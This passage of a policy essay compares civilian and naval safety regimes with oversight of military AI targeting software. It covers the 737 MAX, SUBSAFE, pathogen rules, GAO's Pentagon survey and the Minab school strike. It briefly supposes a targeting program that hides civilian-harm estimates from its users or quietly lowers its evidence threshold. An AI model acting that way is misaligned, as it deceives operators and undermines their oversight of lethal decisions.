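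*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the billion-hour limit shows numerical safety limits are possible for very complex systems, and that rules for AI should include them. But nobody can test for such a limit directly. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, and a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many. Engineers instead combine parts that fail independently. If each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours and either can do the job alone, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

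Software does not wear out, so engineers cannot give it a failure rate as they do for hardware. The aviation standard DO-178 instead requires more checks as the severity of a possible failure rises, including tracing code back to the requirement it implements. Tracing does not work for a neural network, because its weights do not correspond to requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of the alternatives, including mathematical proof, monitoring during use and limits on the design. The review found that none of them is sufficient at every level of severity.

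*Bounding the Black Box* also reports that no commercial crash on record has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That is true only in a narrow sense, because it leaves out crashes in which the software worked as specified but the specification was at fault. This happened with MCAS, a program on Boeing's 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor gave false readings, the program pushed the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

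Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds when it rated the danger of a false MCAS activation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that one of the company's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA. It also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development without updating the safety assessment it had sent to the agency. JSP 936 does not rule out either mistake. For example, a British team may assume that analysts will catch the software's errors without first timing them.

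The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among the five causes that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identified. The others were production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over its regulator. The committee's own *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

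The FAA was also slow to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came within five months of the first. No rule required the FAA to ground the fleet when the estimated risk reached a set level.

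In late 2020 Congress limited what manufacturers may certify for themselves and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws lessons from the case for audits of AI companies. It notes that managers had often overruled technical experts who raised concerns, and concludes that auditors must be genuinely independent and that even a strong regime leaves some risk.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

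Some experiments make a virus or bacterium more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. The US government controls this "gain-of-function" research mainly through funding. It issued a new oversight policy in May 2024. In May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for the riskiest work. The government issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, almost 11 months after the order's deadline.

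The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and requires a review of work that might qualify. Before applying, the scientist in charge must state in writing whether the project falls into that category. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at the institution helps assess its risks and benefits. A single independent body for the whole government then reviews the case, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. A summary of the same title by ASPR (2026), part of the health department, states that every party must attest to compliance before funding or work may proceed.

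If research may have become dangerous, the policy's stop rule requires the lead scientist to halt it immediately and inform the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years for failing to recognise or report such research.

To catch people who wrongly claim that the rules don't apply to them, the policy also allows the independent body to audit up to 25 per cent of these claims at random each year. Suppose teams claim that 200 military programs fall outside the rules for targeting software, and ten of the claims are wrong. Auditing a quarter of the claims would have about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong claim (1 − 0.75^10), although any particular team would have a 75 per cent chance of not being audited.

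The new policy is too recent to judge by results, but some problems are already visible. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording could complicate those rules. The policy also gives agencies inconsistent deadlines for writing their guidance, 180 days in one passage and 120 in another. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline and keeps flagged projects paused until the agency has set its own requirements. A review requirement with no working reviewer is in effect a ban, and critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

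An earlier version of the regime had the opposite problem. The health department began reviewing the riskiest pathogen research in 2017, but it examined only a handful of projects in the first years because it saw only those the funding agency chose to refer.

### SUBSAFE

The US Navy started the SUBSAFE program after USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy thinks happened. At least one pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray shorted electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

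The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last refit, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, which was as many as it could test without delaying the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in total. That result would have triggered almost any stop rule, yet the ship went to sea. EB Landing's *Lessons From the Loss of USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2026), a page from a submarine builder, also blames the loss on overconfidence in existing methods, missing documents, poor training and schedule pressure.

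SUBSAFE deliberately covers only the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan told Congress that mission success was "simply a side benefit" of the programme. Because the scope is so narrow, an inspector can tell from a drawing whether a valve is inside the SUBSAFE boundary.

Three independent offices share control, an arrangement the U.S. Navy calls "separation of powers" in its slides. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. The technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides on any exceptions. The safety and quality office audits everyone's work. To certify a submarine, the manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two present and in agreement, and any of the three can halt the process until a problem is resolved. The senior official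 must also confirm that any dissent has been discussed and settled.

The main approvals come before sea trials and again before unrestricted operations, but some conditions apply earlier. Contracts must include the safety requirements, and the Navy must evaluate and authorise each organisation before it does SUBSAFE work. Workers then sign a record of every weld, material and test inside the boundary, and the Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. It will not certify a part without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Anyone who later repairs a part inside the boundary must sign for opening it up and for restoring it. Auditors examine both individual submarines and the organisations that work on them, including the Navy's headquarters.

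Sullivan reported that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After that it lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. The Navy has not reported the loss of a certified submarine since he testified. This comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the earlier losses involved primitive submarines or wartime conditions. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963 the rate was nearer one every six years, and SUBSAFE would not have prevented all of those losses. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about ten more submarines by 2026. Better designs and training probably account for some of the improvement.

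SUBSAFE has had lapses too. The Navy set up the independent safety and quality office only in 1985, and the office's audits found discrepancies. A senior review group then found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. The system also depends on honest records. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State admitted falsifying strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines over about three decades, which the Navy's audits had not caught. In 2003 Sullivan worried that staff cuts would leave too few engineers to oversee the work.

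### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What needs approval early | Who decides | Main evidence | Who can stop the work | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Construction | NRC | Safety analysis report | NRC | Neglect of operators before Three Mile Island |
| Medical devices | Risky trials on people | FDA and an ethics board | Laboratory and animal tests, trial plan | FDA, ethics board or company | A hip implant sold without a trial |
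| Civil aircraft | Test flights, but not design work | FAA, partly through the maker's staff | Failure analysis, tests and software records | FAA | 737 MAX |
| Pathogen research | Federal funding | Funding agency, after independent review | Written statements and a risk assessment | Lead scientist or funding agency | Few referrals, vague terms, long pause |
| SUBSAFE | Contractors and, later, sea trials | Senior Navy official, with two other offices agreeing | Signed records of work and tests | Any of the three offices | Complacency and falsified tests |

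SUBSAFE and civil aviation have the clearest evidence of success. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. In both regimes, the builder has to prove the design is safe, and missing proof counts against the design. Both define in advance the harm they exist to prevent, keep records for as long as the product is in use, and reopen an approval when the design changes. Investigators examine each disaster, and officials then change the rules.

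The failures have more in common than the successes. Boeing, the foundry and the institutions that referred pathogen projects all supplied the evidence on which they were judged, and nobody checked enough of it. The engineers who designed Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX also made untested assumptions about how people would respond to misleading information from a machine. Software that informs lethal decisions is vulnerable to both problems, since the supplier usually has the test data and safe use depends on a person catching the software's mistakes.

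### Buyer, user and judge in one department

A defence ministry usually writes the requirement for a system, pays for it, uses it and decides whether it is safe enough. In the United States, all the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 work in the Pentagon. In Britain, an AI project can go to ministers for approval, but they too belong to the defence ministry.

Nuclear regulation shows why a regulator should be separate from the body that promotes the industry. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up partly because of this conflict. Japan kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the 2011 Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

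Civilian regulators mostly do not oversee military systems. The NRC does not license the Navy's reactors, and the FAA does not certify fighter aircraft. The European Union followed the same pattern in its AI Act of 2024, the first broad law on AI by a major power. Article 2(3) excludes AI that any public body or company sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the context of lethal force.

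The exclusion depends on use. If a police force takes over a military image classifier, the Act applies to that use, and it also covers products sold for both civilian and military purposes. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) lists the Act among the laws that European defence software has to respect, which is right for such mixed products. A program built only to rank targets, including people, falls outside the Act, so it would not face the strict duties imposed on software that ranks job applicants unless a government adopted similar ones itself.

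SUBSAFE suggests that a department can judge its own safety if it gives the judges separate authority. But that separation is easier to undo than a law, as the cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office showed. The independence of civilian regulators is not guaranteed either. President Trump dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners in June 2025.

Britain has gone further than the United States in one area, by setting up a separate regulator for military aviation. The Ministry of Defence did this after a 2009 official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The review found that the aircraft's safety case, the written argument that it was safe to fly, was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. JSP 936 does not set up an equivalent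 body for AI.

### The case for civilian standards in military AI

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes the fullest argument for applying these standards to military AI, including decision support. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. They point out that American engineers developed modern risk analysis for nuclear systems during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition with China is a poor reason to abandon it. They draw on the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought technical experts should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept, and they argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs.

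They also criticise general benchmarks. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against requirements for its use, and there is no test for vehicles in general. A language model's score on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that it can summarise a target file. This part of the argument is persuasive and applies equally to government frameworks that assess a model without its users.

Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale that engineers use to rate safety functions by how often they fail when needed. The lowest of its four levels allows failure in 1 to 10 per cent of cases and the highest in 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. In the British target-ranking example, the team assumed that analysts would catch 95 per cent of errors. Even if that assumption were correct, the check would miss 5 per cent of errors and reach only the lowest level. If the analysts caught only half the errors, the check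 would not qualify for any level.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) takes a similar position and calls for AI researchers to help set performance thresholds and anticipate failures. Wood, who defends autonomous weapons, argues that critics should assess a weapon's reliability as part of the institution that uses it rather than in isolation. This is the right method, but it can count against a weapon as easily as in its favour. MCAS, for example, looked acceptable on paper because Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly.

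*Machine Failing* (2024) notes that American submarine and aircraft carrier crews have excellent safety records with complex technology, and that scholars have proposed their organisations as a model for managing autonomous weapons. But it criticises such theories as too narrow in what they examine, and traces some military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. On that view, copying a submarine crew's discipline would come too late if the contract had already fixed a bad design.

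The comparison with civilian industry rests on several premises, and some hold better than others.

### An enemy who adapts

An enemy who learns how a detector works will change their camouflage, so a failure rate measured in March may be wrong by April. Aircraft inspectors don't face this problem with metal fatigue, which doesn't adapt to their schedule. Sofia and colleagues accept that civilian technology is not automatically ready for war, and call for adversarial testing before it is put to military use.

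Some civilian regulation does account for deliberate attacks, though. The NRC specifies the kind of attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat, and a mock force tries to break in at least every three years. A military could similarly specify the decoys, jamming and corrupted data that targeting software must withstand, and have its own deception specialists try to fool the software.

The main difference is the pace of change. A nuclear plant's guards can train for years against much the same threat, but Sofia and colleagues describe defence software that must change within days. They recommend incremental certification, in which a change to one module requires a new review of only the parts of the safety argument it affects. This should work for ordinary code with clear boundaries between modules. It is less reliable for a retrained model because retraining can change any part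 of its behaviour, so the team would still have to rerun its tests of the whole model.

### Secrecy

Outsiders can read much of the NRC's licensing file for a reactor and the official investigation of an air crash, but not a targeting system's error rates, which an enemy would particularly want to see.

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, worked without that openness. The Navy began releasing most of the records of its Thresher inquiry only in 2020, after a retired submarine officer sued. By then the programme had been using rules shaped partly by the secret inquiry for more than half a century. Independent engineers with security clearances could therefore do for targeting software much of what a public regulator does for aircraft.

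Secrecy still removes outside pressure. The House committee published Boeing's internal messages, and passengers and pilots knew what had happened. If a classified review finds a dangerous fault in a targeting system and the programme's managers ignore the finding, only a few people will know, and they need a right to report it to the legislature.

### Harm that is partly intended

Civil aviation regulators aim for zero deaths, but a limit on total deaths makes no sense for a weapon, which may have failed if it kills nobody. Some medical treatments also injure the patient in order to cure a disease, and regulators deal with this by defining which harms are side effects. For targeting software, the corresponding harms are strikes on the wrong target and civilian casualties well above the forecast. Failing to identify a real launcher also leads to people being harmed, and should count as a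 separate kind of error.

The law of war requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against the military gain in each attack, so regulators cannot set one tolerable level of harm for all attacks. They can still limit how often a system's forecast of that harm may be badly wrong.

A deeper difference is who suffers from mistakes. Sullivan told Congress that many designers and senior managers go to sea on a submarine's trials. Pilots travel with their passengers, patients can sue and people who live near a reactor can vote. Targeting errors mostly kill foreign civilians, who have no say in how the software is built. SUBSAFE may owe much of its success to the Navy's motive to protect its own sailors and some of its most expensive ships. That motive would be weaker for targeting software, so rules copied from SUBSAFE would need stronger outside enforcement to have the same effect.

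### Few reliable failure counts

The aviation industry learns from tens of millions of flights a year, and a crash is hard to miss. Targeting errors may never be discovered, so a military cannot calculate a trustworthy accident rate for its software or tell whether the software meets a limit such as one in a billion.

Nuclear regulation is a better model in this respect. Core meltdowns are too rare for the NRC to judge a plant by counting them, so it relies on analysis of how smaller failures could combine, data on valves and pumps, and near misses like the one in Ohio. A military could likewise measure failures in parts of its targeting process, such as stale maps, planted errors that go unnoticed, and wrong labels at known sites. The method is more limited for targeting, because engineers can check whether a valve stuck, but nobody may be able to visit a destroyed building. Component data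 are therefore useful for finding weak points, but officials should distrust any overall accident rate derived from them.

### The cost of going without

Delays in civilian regulation can also do harm. Patients die waiting for devices, and a pause in pathogen research may slow the next vaccine. Regulators respond by offering faster routes to approval. The pathogen policy allows a 30-day review in a declared emergency or when work is critical to national security, though other laws still apply. Directive 3000.09's waiver for urgent need instead removes the senior review altogether. A shorter review would be better for most urgent cases.

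Sofia and colleagues raise a harder objection. Traditional safety engineering makes a system halt when it meets conditions outside its tested range, but in war, they argue, carrying on in a degraded state is often better because inaction can itself be a failure. They also want systems that can adjust how much risk they accept while in use. They are right about carrying on, which passenger aircraft must also do because they cannot halt in mid-air. But letting targeting software adjust its own risk is dangerous. If the program lowers the evidence it requires to identify a target when a battle gets busy, the operator may see more targets without knowing why. A commander should make that change openly and for a limited time.

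A fair test of military AI software would require it to beat the method it replaces overall and also to stay within a limit on its worst repeated error. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick for acceptable risk, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That goes too far: if a detector makes half as many serious errors as the staff it would replace, refusing it could lead to more deaths. But they are right that an average can hide a new danger. A flawed model could mislabel every ambulance in a city on the same afternoon, whereas a human team might mislabel scattered vehicles.

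### Which features carry over

| Civilian or Navy feature | Use for targeting software |
|---|---|
| A narrow definition of the harm to prevent | Carries over, if it covers wrong targets and bad harm forecasts |
| A technical authority outside the programme | Carries over, with protection in law |
| No approval without signed evidence | Carries over, with spot checks of the supplier's data |
| A plan to undo early work | Carries over, especially for prototypes |
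| Pre-agreed plans for changes | Carries over for models the military controls |
| Approval that lasts for years | Does not carry over, because enemies and models change |
| A limit based on accident rates | Does not carry over without reliable counts |
| Public licensing files | Carries over only in summary |
| Automatic halt outside tested conditions | Carries over where there is time to use another method |

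A military would probably gain most from copying the whole SUBSAFE arrangement rather than any single rule. It could give a small technical office the sole purpose of preventing machine learning errors from leading to strikes on the wrong people or to far more civilian deaths than the commander accepted. The office would draw a boundary around every module that can cause such an error, set the standards inside it and decide on exceptions. A separate audit office would check the records, and both offices would have to agree before the programme could ask a senior official for approval. Neither office would be responsible for speed, cost or the number of targets struck.

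The Navy limits how deep a submarine can dive if its certification has lapsed. A similar rule for machine learning systems would limit their use. An uncertified detector could stay in service for tasks in which staff have days to check each output, such as planning against fixed sites, but could not be used for urgent targets. Commanders would keep some use of the system, and the programme would have a reason to finish the work needed for certification.

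Such an office would take many years to set up if it had to cover everything. The Navy issued its first certification criteria within nine months of losing Thresher and changed them 37 times over the next 11 years. A military could start the same way, with one targeting system and a short list of requirements. It would also need to keep enough engineers in the technical office to check a supplier's evidence and reject it if necessary. Otherwise, the office would end up depending on the builder, as the FAA did with MCAS.

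## Whether militaries keep such rules

Public evidence on whether militaries follow their own rules for AI is thin, and much of it comes from the militaries themselves. The best outside check is a survey of ten Pentagon projects in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026.

### Ten Pentagon projects

The survey covered the Pentagon's six "Responsible AI" tenets, which the deputy defence secretary set out in a memo in May 2021. The tenets deal with governance, users' trust in a system, checks throughout the system's life, requirements, work with allies and industry, and staff. Ten parts of the department each answered for one project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten, which include the Army, the Navy, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition.

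Officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, which reports these results:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 offices had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements | 4 officials said that none matched the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
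| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

A careful office should find some risks, so the four offices that had found none are more worrying than the six that had identified some, especially if any of the four builds software that recognises targets.

The answers on requirements matter most for oversight before development, because developers build and test a system to meet its requirements. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). That may excuse a team that does not yet know how it will monitor its system, but it is a weaker excuse for requirements that ignore the tenets, since a team should write its requirements first.

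Ten projects cannot show how common these problems are. The Pentagon's AI office counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. The ten were not a random sample, and GAO warned against generalising from them. Even if they had been, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Officials were also describing their own projects, so the results may be too favourable. They answered before Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, so the survey cannot show that strategy's effect on compliance.

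A project that ignored the tenets also did not necessarily break a rule. Czyz told NPR that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction, though the department had signalled that its staff should carry them out. The survey therefore measures how far officials follow strong advice, not whether they obey binding rules such as Directive 3000.09. The reported answers also do not show whether any project had senior sign-off or an adversarial review.

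The Pentagon had also let its support for the tenets weaken. Its Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from different parts of the department discuss common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The council has met again since, but still has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it meets. The division that helps projects apply the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan for the work, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

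GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed by email to do both, but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR.

### Britain's report on itself

Britain's rules are binding, so compliance should be easier to judge. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) came out 11 months after JSP 936 and summarises the first yearly statements from the senior officers for AI that the policy requires.

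The ministry had put the basic structure in place. Seventeen organisations had appointed an officer, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the agency that runs the ministry's oil pipelines. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some had added the policy's requirements to checks they already used, and a few had set up AI centres as a single point of entry for projects.

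Every statement listed the shortage of suitably qualified people as a problem, and the ministry calls it the most significant one. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms with suppliers. Turning the general policy into guidance for particular uses "remains an ongoing task", and the ministry describes its whole effort as being at "a formative stage".

These are frank admissions for a government document, and they match the American findings on staff. But the ministry is reporting on itself, using statements by officers whose job includes promoting the policy. It concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity" without publishing figures for either. The report does not state how many projects received each risk rating, how many approvals senior officials refused, or whether anyone halted work under paragraph 91 of JSP 936. Its summary urges the ministry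 to act on "the report's recommendations", but no section sets them out.

The officers' role is also narrower than the title suggests, because they make sure procedures exist but do not test or certify any system. An officer could therefore sign an accurate statement about an organisation whose target-ranking tool has never had a realistic trial. Auditors could close much of this gap by choosing a few projects at random each year and checking the evidence behind their ratings.

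### Strikes by Israel and the Netherlands

No comparable survey of military AI projects seems to exist for Israel or the Netherlands. Inquiries into particular strikes show how well their forces followed targeting rules, though neither of the two cases below has a known link to AI.

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three vehicles of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza and killed seven aid workers. Within a week, the Israeli military published its main findings, which were that its officers had misidentified people in the convoy and attacked in breach of the military's own procedures. It dismissed two of the officers.

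In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government did not publicly admit its role until 2019. A Dutch officer had the power to veto the strike, but an independent commission reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on American information about the target. The officer had little independent basis for a veto, as would an analyst who must approve a target using only the software's own summary.

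### The argument from speed

Some officials would argue that strict compliance is the wrong goal. Hegseth made this case in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), he gave a speech at SpaceX three days later, where he complained that the Pentagon worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". The argument is that delay is dangerous because military AI is a race, that reviews cause delay, and that an imperfect system is therefore a smaller risk than a late one.

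In the strategy, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. The AI office must rank projects by speed and impact. One of seven priority projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and had six months to give its first demonstration. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects their missions. Hegseth does not ask for a measure of how often a system is wrong, though an error rate could in principle count as part of the system's effect on a mission.

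The first premise is partly right. GAO agrees that rivals are investing heavily in military AI, and a force that takes a day to find a missile launcher will lose to one that takes ten minutes. But the strategy includes no estimate of the harm a month's delay would cause. Hegseth also describes the United States as already ahead, and a force in the lead has more time to check its work than one trying to catch up.

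Figures for the second premise are scarce. The Pentagon has not published how long its senior review of autonomous weapons takes, and Britain's report gives no approval times. Courtney reports that authorising software on military networks takes three to six months, but this is mainly for a security check. Civilian reviews have deadlines of 30 days for medical trials and normally 90 days for pathogen research. A 2011 Pentagon study of complaints that testers delayed weapons programmes found little evidence that they were usually the cause. Reviews take time, but Hegseth's "months and years" describes a whole bureaucracy, and skipping a four-week review would save little time for a programme that waits a year for its contract.

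The third step depends on how bad the imperfection is. In AI research, "alignment" means how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers intend. The strategy does not define "imperfect alignment", which could cover both a clumsy summary and a program that hides civilian-harm estimates from its users. Every system is imperfect, so it is more useful to ask whether the staff already know a system's faults or will discover them in use.

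Suppose that one targeting system in ten has a hidden fault that will kill 175 people, and that a four-week review would catch half of such faults. The review would then save about nine lives per system on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 175 = 8.75). By this rough estimate, the review is worth doing if the four-week delay would cause fewer deaths than that. In peacetime the delay would probably cause almost none, because nobody is using the system to choose targets. It could cause far more if a city is under missile attack.

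These numbers are invented, and they leave out the slower loss that worries Hegseth most. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, a four-week review takes up almost a third of each model's life, and a rival that skips reviews will always have newer software. Hegseth asks staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war" even in peacetime, when most development happens. This delay is the best reason to prepare tests in advance, but it does not justify dropping them in peacetime.

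### Whether reliable systems spread faster

The usual reply to Hegseth is that careful work speeds adoption. The Pentagon itself argued in 2022 that responsible AI would overcome users' hesitation, and GAO repeats the point. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that a clear policy gave project teams more confidence and helped companies understand what the ministry wanted.

Too little shared guidance hindered some Pentagon teams. Bot Mutiny reports that while the department's council was not meeting, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought it could have helped with. The Air Force had trouble finding out what others were doing as it built its own oversight. Failures also cause delay. After the second 737 MAX crash, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, far longer than Boeing would have needed to time more pilots in a simulator.

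But the reply that reviews speed adoption is weaker than its supporters suggest. Maven spread quickly with almost no public information about its errors. People adopt software because it saves them work or their commander uses it. The cadets studied by Kahn and colleagues did follow an adviser more readily if they believed it was well tested, but the researchers assigned that description at random, so a false claim would have worked as well as a true one. A programme that wants rapid adoption may need only a reputation for testing. Reviews are worth having because they prevent wrong strikes, and the case for them should not depend on whether they also speed adoption.

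### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the dead at 175 or more, the highest civilian toll of the war, and reported that the Pentagon, in its early findings, blamed an American "targeting error". In a preliminary assessment, Central Command pointed to outdated maps.

The military opened a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post article based on CNN reporting, said that the results were still unreleased and that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). As of early December,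 the findings still do not appear to be public.

A United Nations fact-finding mission went further in September. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission had reasonable grounds to believe the United States carried out the strike and another on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, so Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* writes of "possible" crimes. The same experts accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so blaming an old map does not settle whether the strike was lawful.

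It is still unknown whether AI played any part in the school strike. American forces were using Maven to choose targets that day, but this does not show that Maven proposed the school as a target. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That is an outsider's view from the first month of the war, and no published inquiry has confirmed it or ruled it out.

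If staff took the site from an old target file and no machine learning was involved, the three conditions would not have applied. In that case, ordinary targeting checks were the only protection, and they failed. The conditions could have helped only if a program had used the outdated record to rank the site or match a weapon to it.

In that case, senior sign-off alone would probably have missed the error, because an official who approves a program years earlier cannot know what happens inside one building in Minab. As a condition of approval, the official could have required that every record show when someone last confirmed the site's use, and that a named person keep those dates current.

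Adversarial review had the best chance of finding the general problem of outdated records. Suppose that 2 per cent of the records in a target database are out of date. Reviewers who check 200 random records against recent imagery and local sources have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one bad record (1 − 0.98^200). But if the database holds 13,000 sites, about as many as American forces struck in the war, the chance that the sample includes the school is only 1.5 per cent. The review would therefore save the school only if the programme responded by rechecking the other records. At ten minutes a site, 20 people could do that in under three weeks. Time pressure is a weak reason to skip this work, because a school does not move.

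A stop-and-escalate rule could have worked if it had sent records older than, say, a year to an analyst. But the rule depends on what the date means. If a clerk had corrected a spelling in the file in January, and the database counted that as an update, the program would have treated the record as new. A trigger based on counting errors would also have failed if the testers had relied on the same map.

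The rule could still have protected other buildings after the strike. Once the military suspected that old data was to blame, it could have paused attacks on every site whose record came from the same source until staff had rechecked the records. The campaign lasted another 37 days, and public sources do not show whether anyone ordered such a pause.

If a model had misread a recent image of the school instead, reviewers might have caught the fault by testing the model on schools, clinics and mosques near military bases. A single such mistake would not have been enough to set off a trigger based on error counts. The unpublished investigation matters partly because an old record and a bad classifier need different remedies, and the teams building the next system need to know which problem to fix.

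### How programmes avoid the rules

Most ways of avoiding such rules don't require lying. Waivers are the most open method, and the January strategy makes it easier to waive a rule than to withhold data. Anyone in the Pentagon who denies the AI office's request for data must justify the denial within seven days, but the strategy does not require the monthly board that waives internal rules to give reasons. The Department of War put the board under the under secretary for research and engineering, who also receives monthly progress reports on the priority projects and is one of three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. One person is therefore responsible for both speed and part of the check on it. Publishing the number of waivers, with a one-line explanation of each, would at least show which rules the board waives most often.

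The AI office, which used to report to the deputy defence secretary, has reported to the same under secretary since August 2025. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the office's predecessor, thought the move signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Supporters called it the next step in a uniform push for AI. For oversight, the office's rank matters less than whether its head can object to a project that the under secretary wants to finish.

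Relabelling is harder to see, because a team can call its work an experiment, a pilot or an office tool, and each name may be accurate when chosen. The strategy's GenAI.mil project aims to give leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification. Staff who work on targets could then use AI in a target file without starting a project. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that AI is now too common to treat as experimental and should be managed as ordinary technology. That is sensible for payroll software, but a target-ranking tool still needs its special checks, however familiar it becomes.

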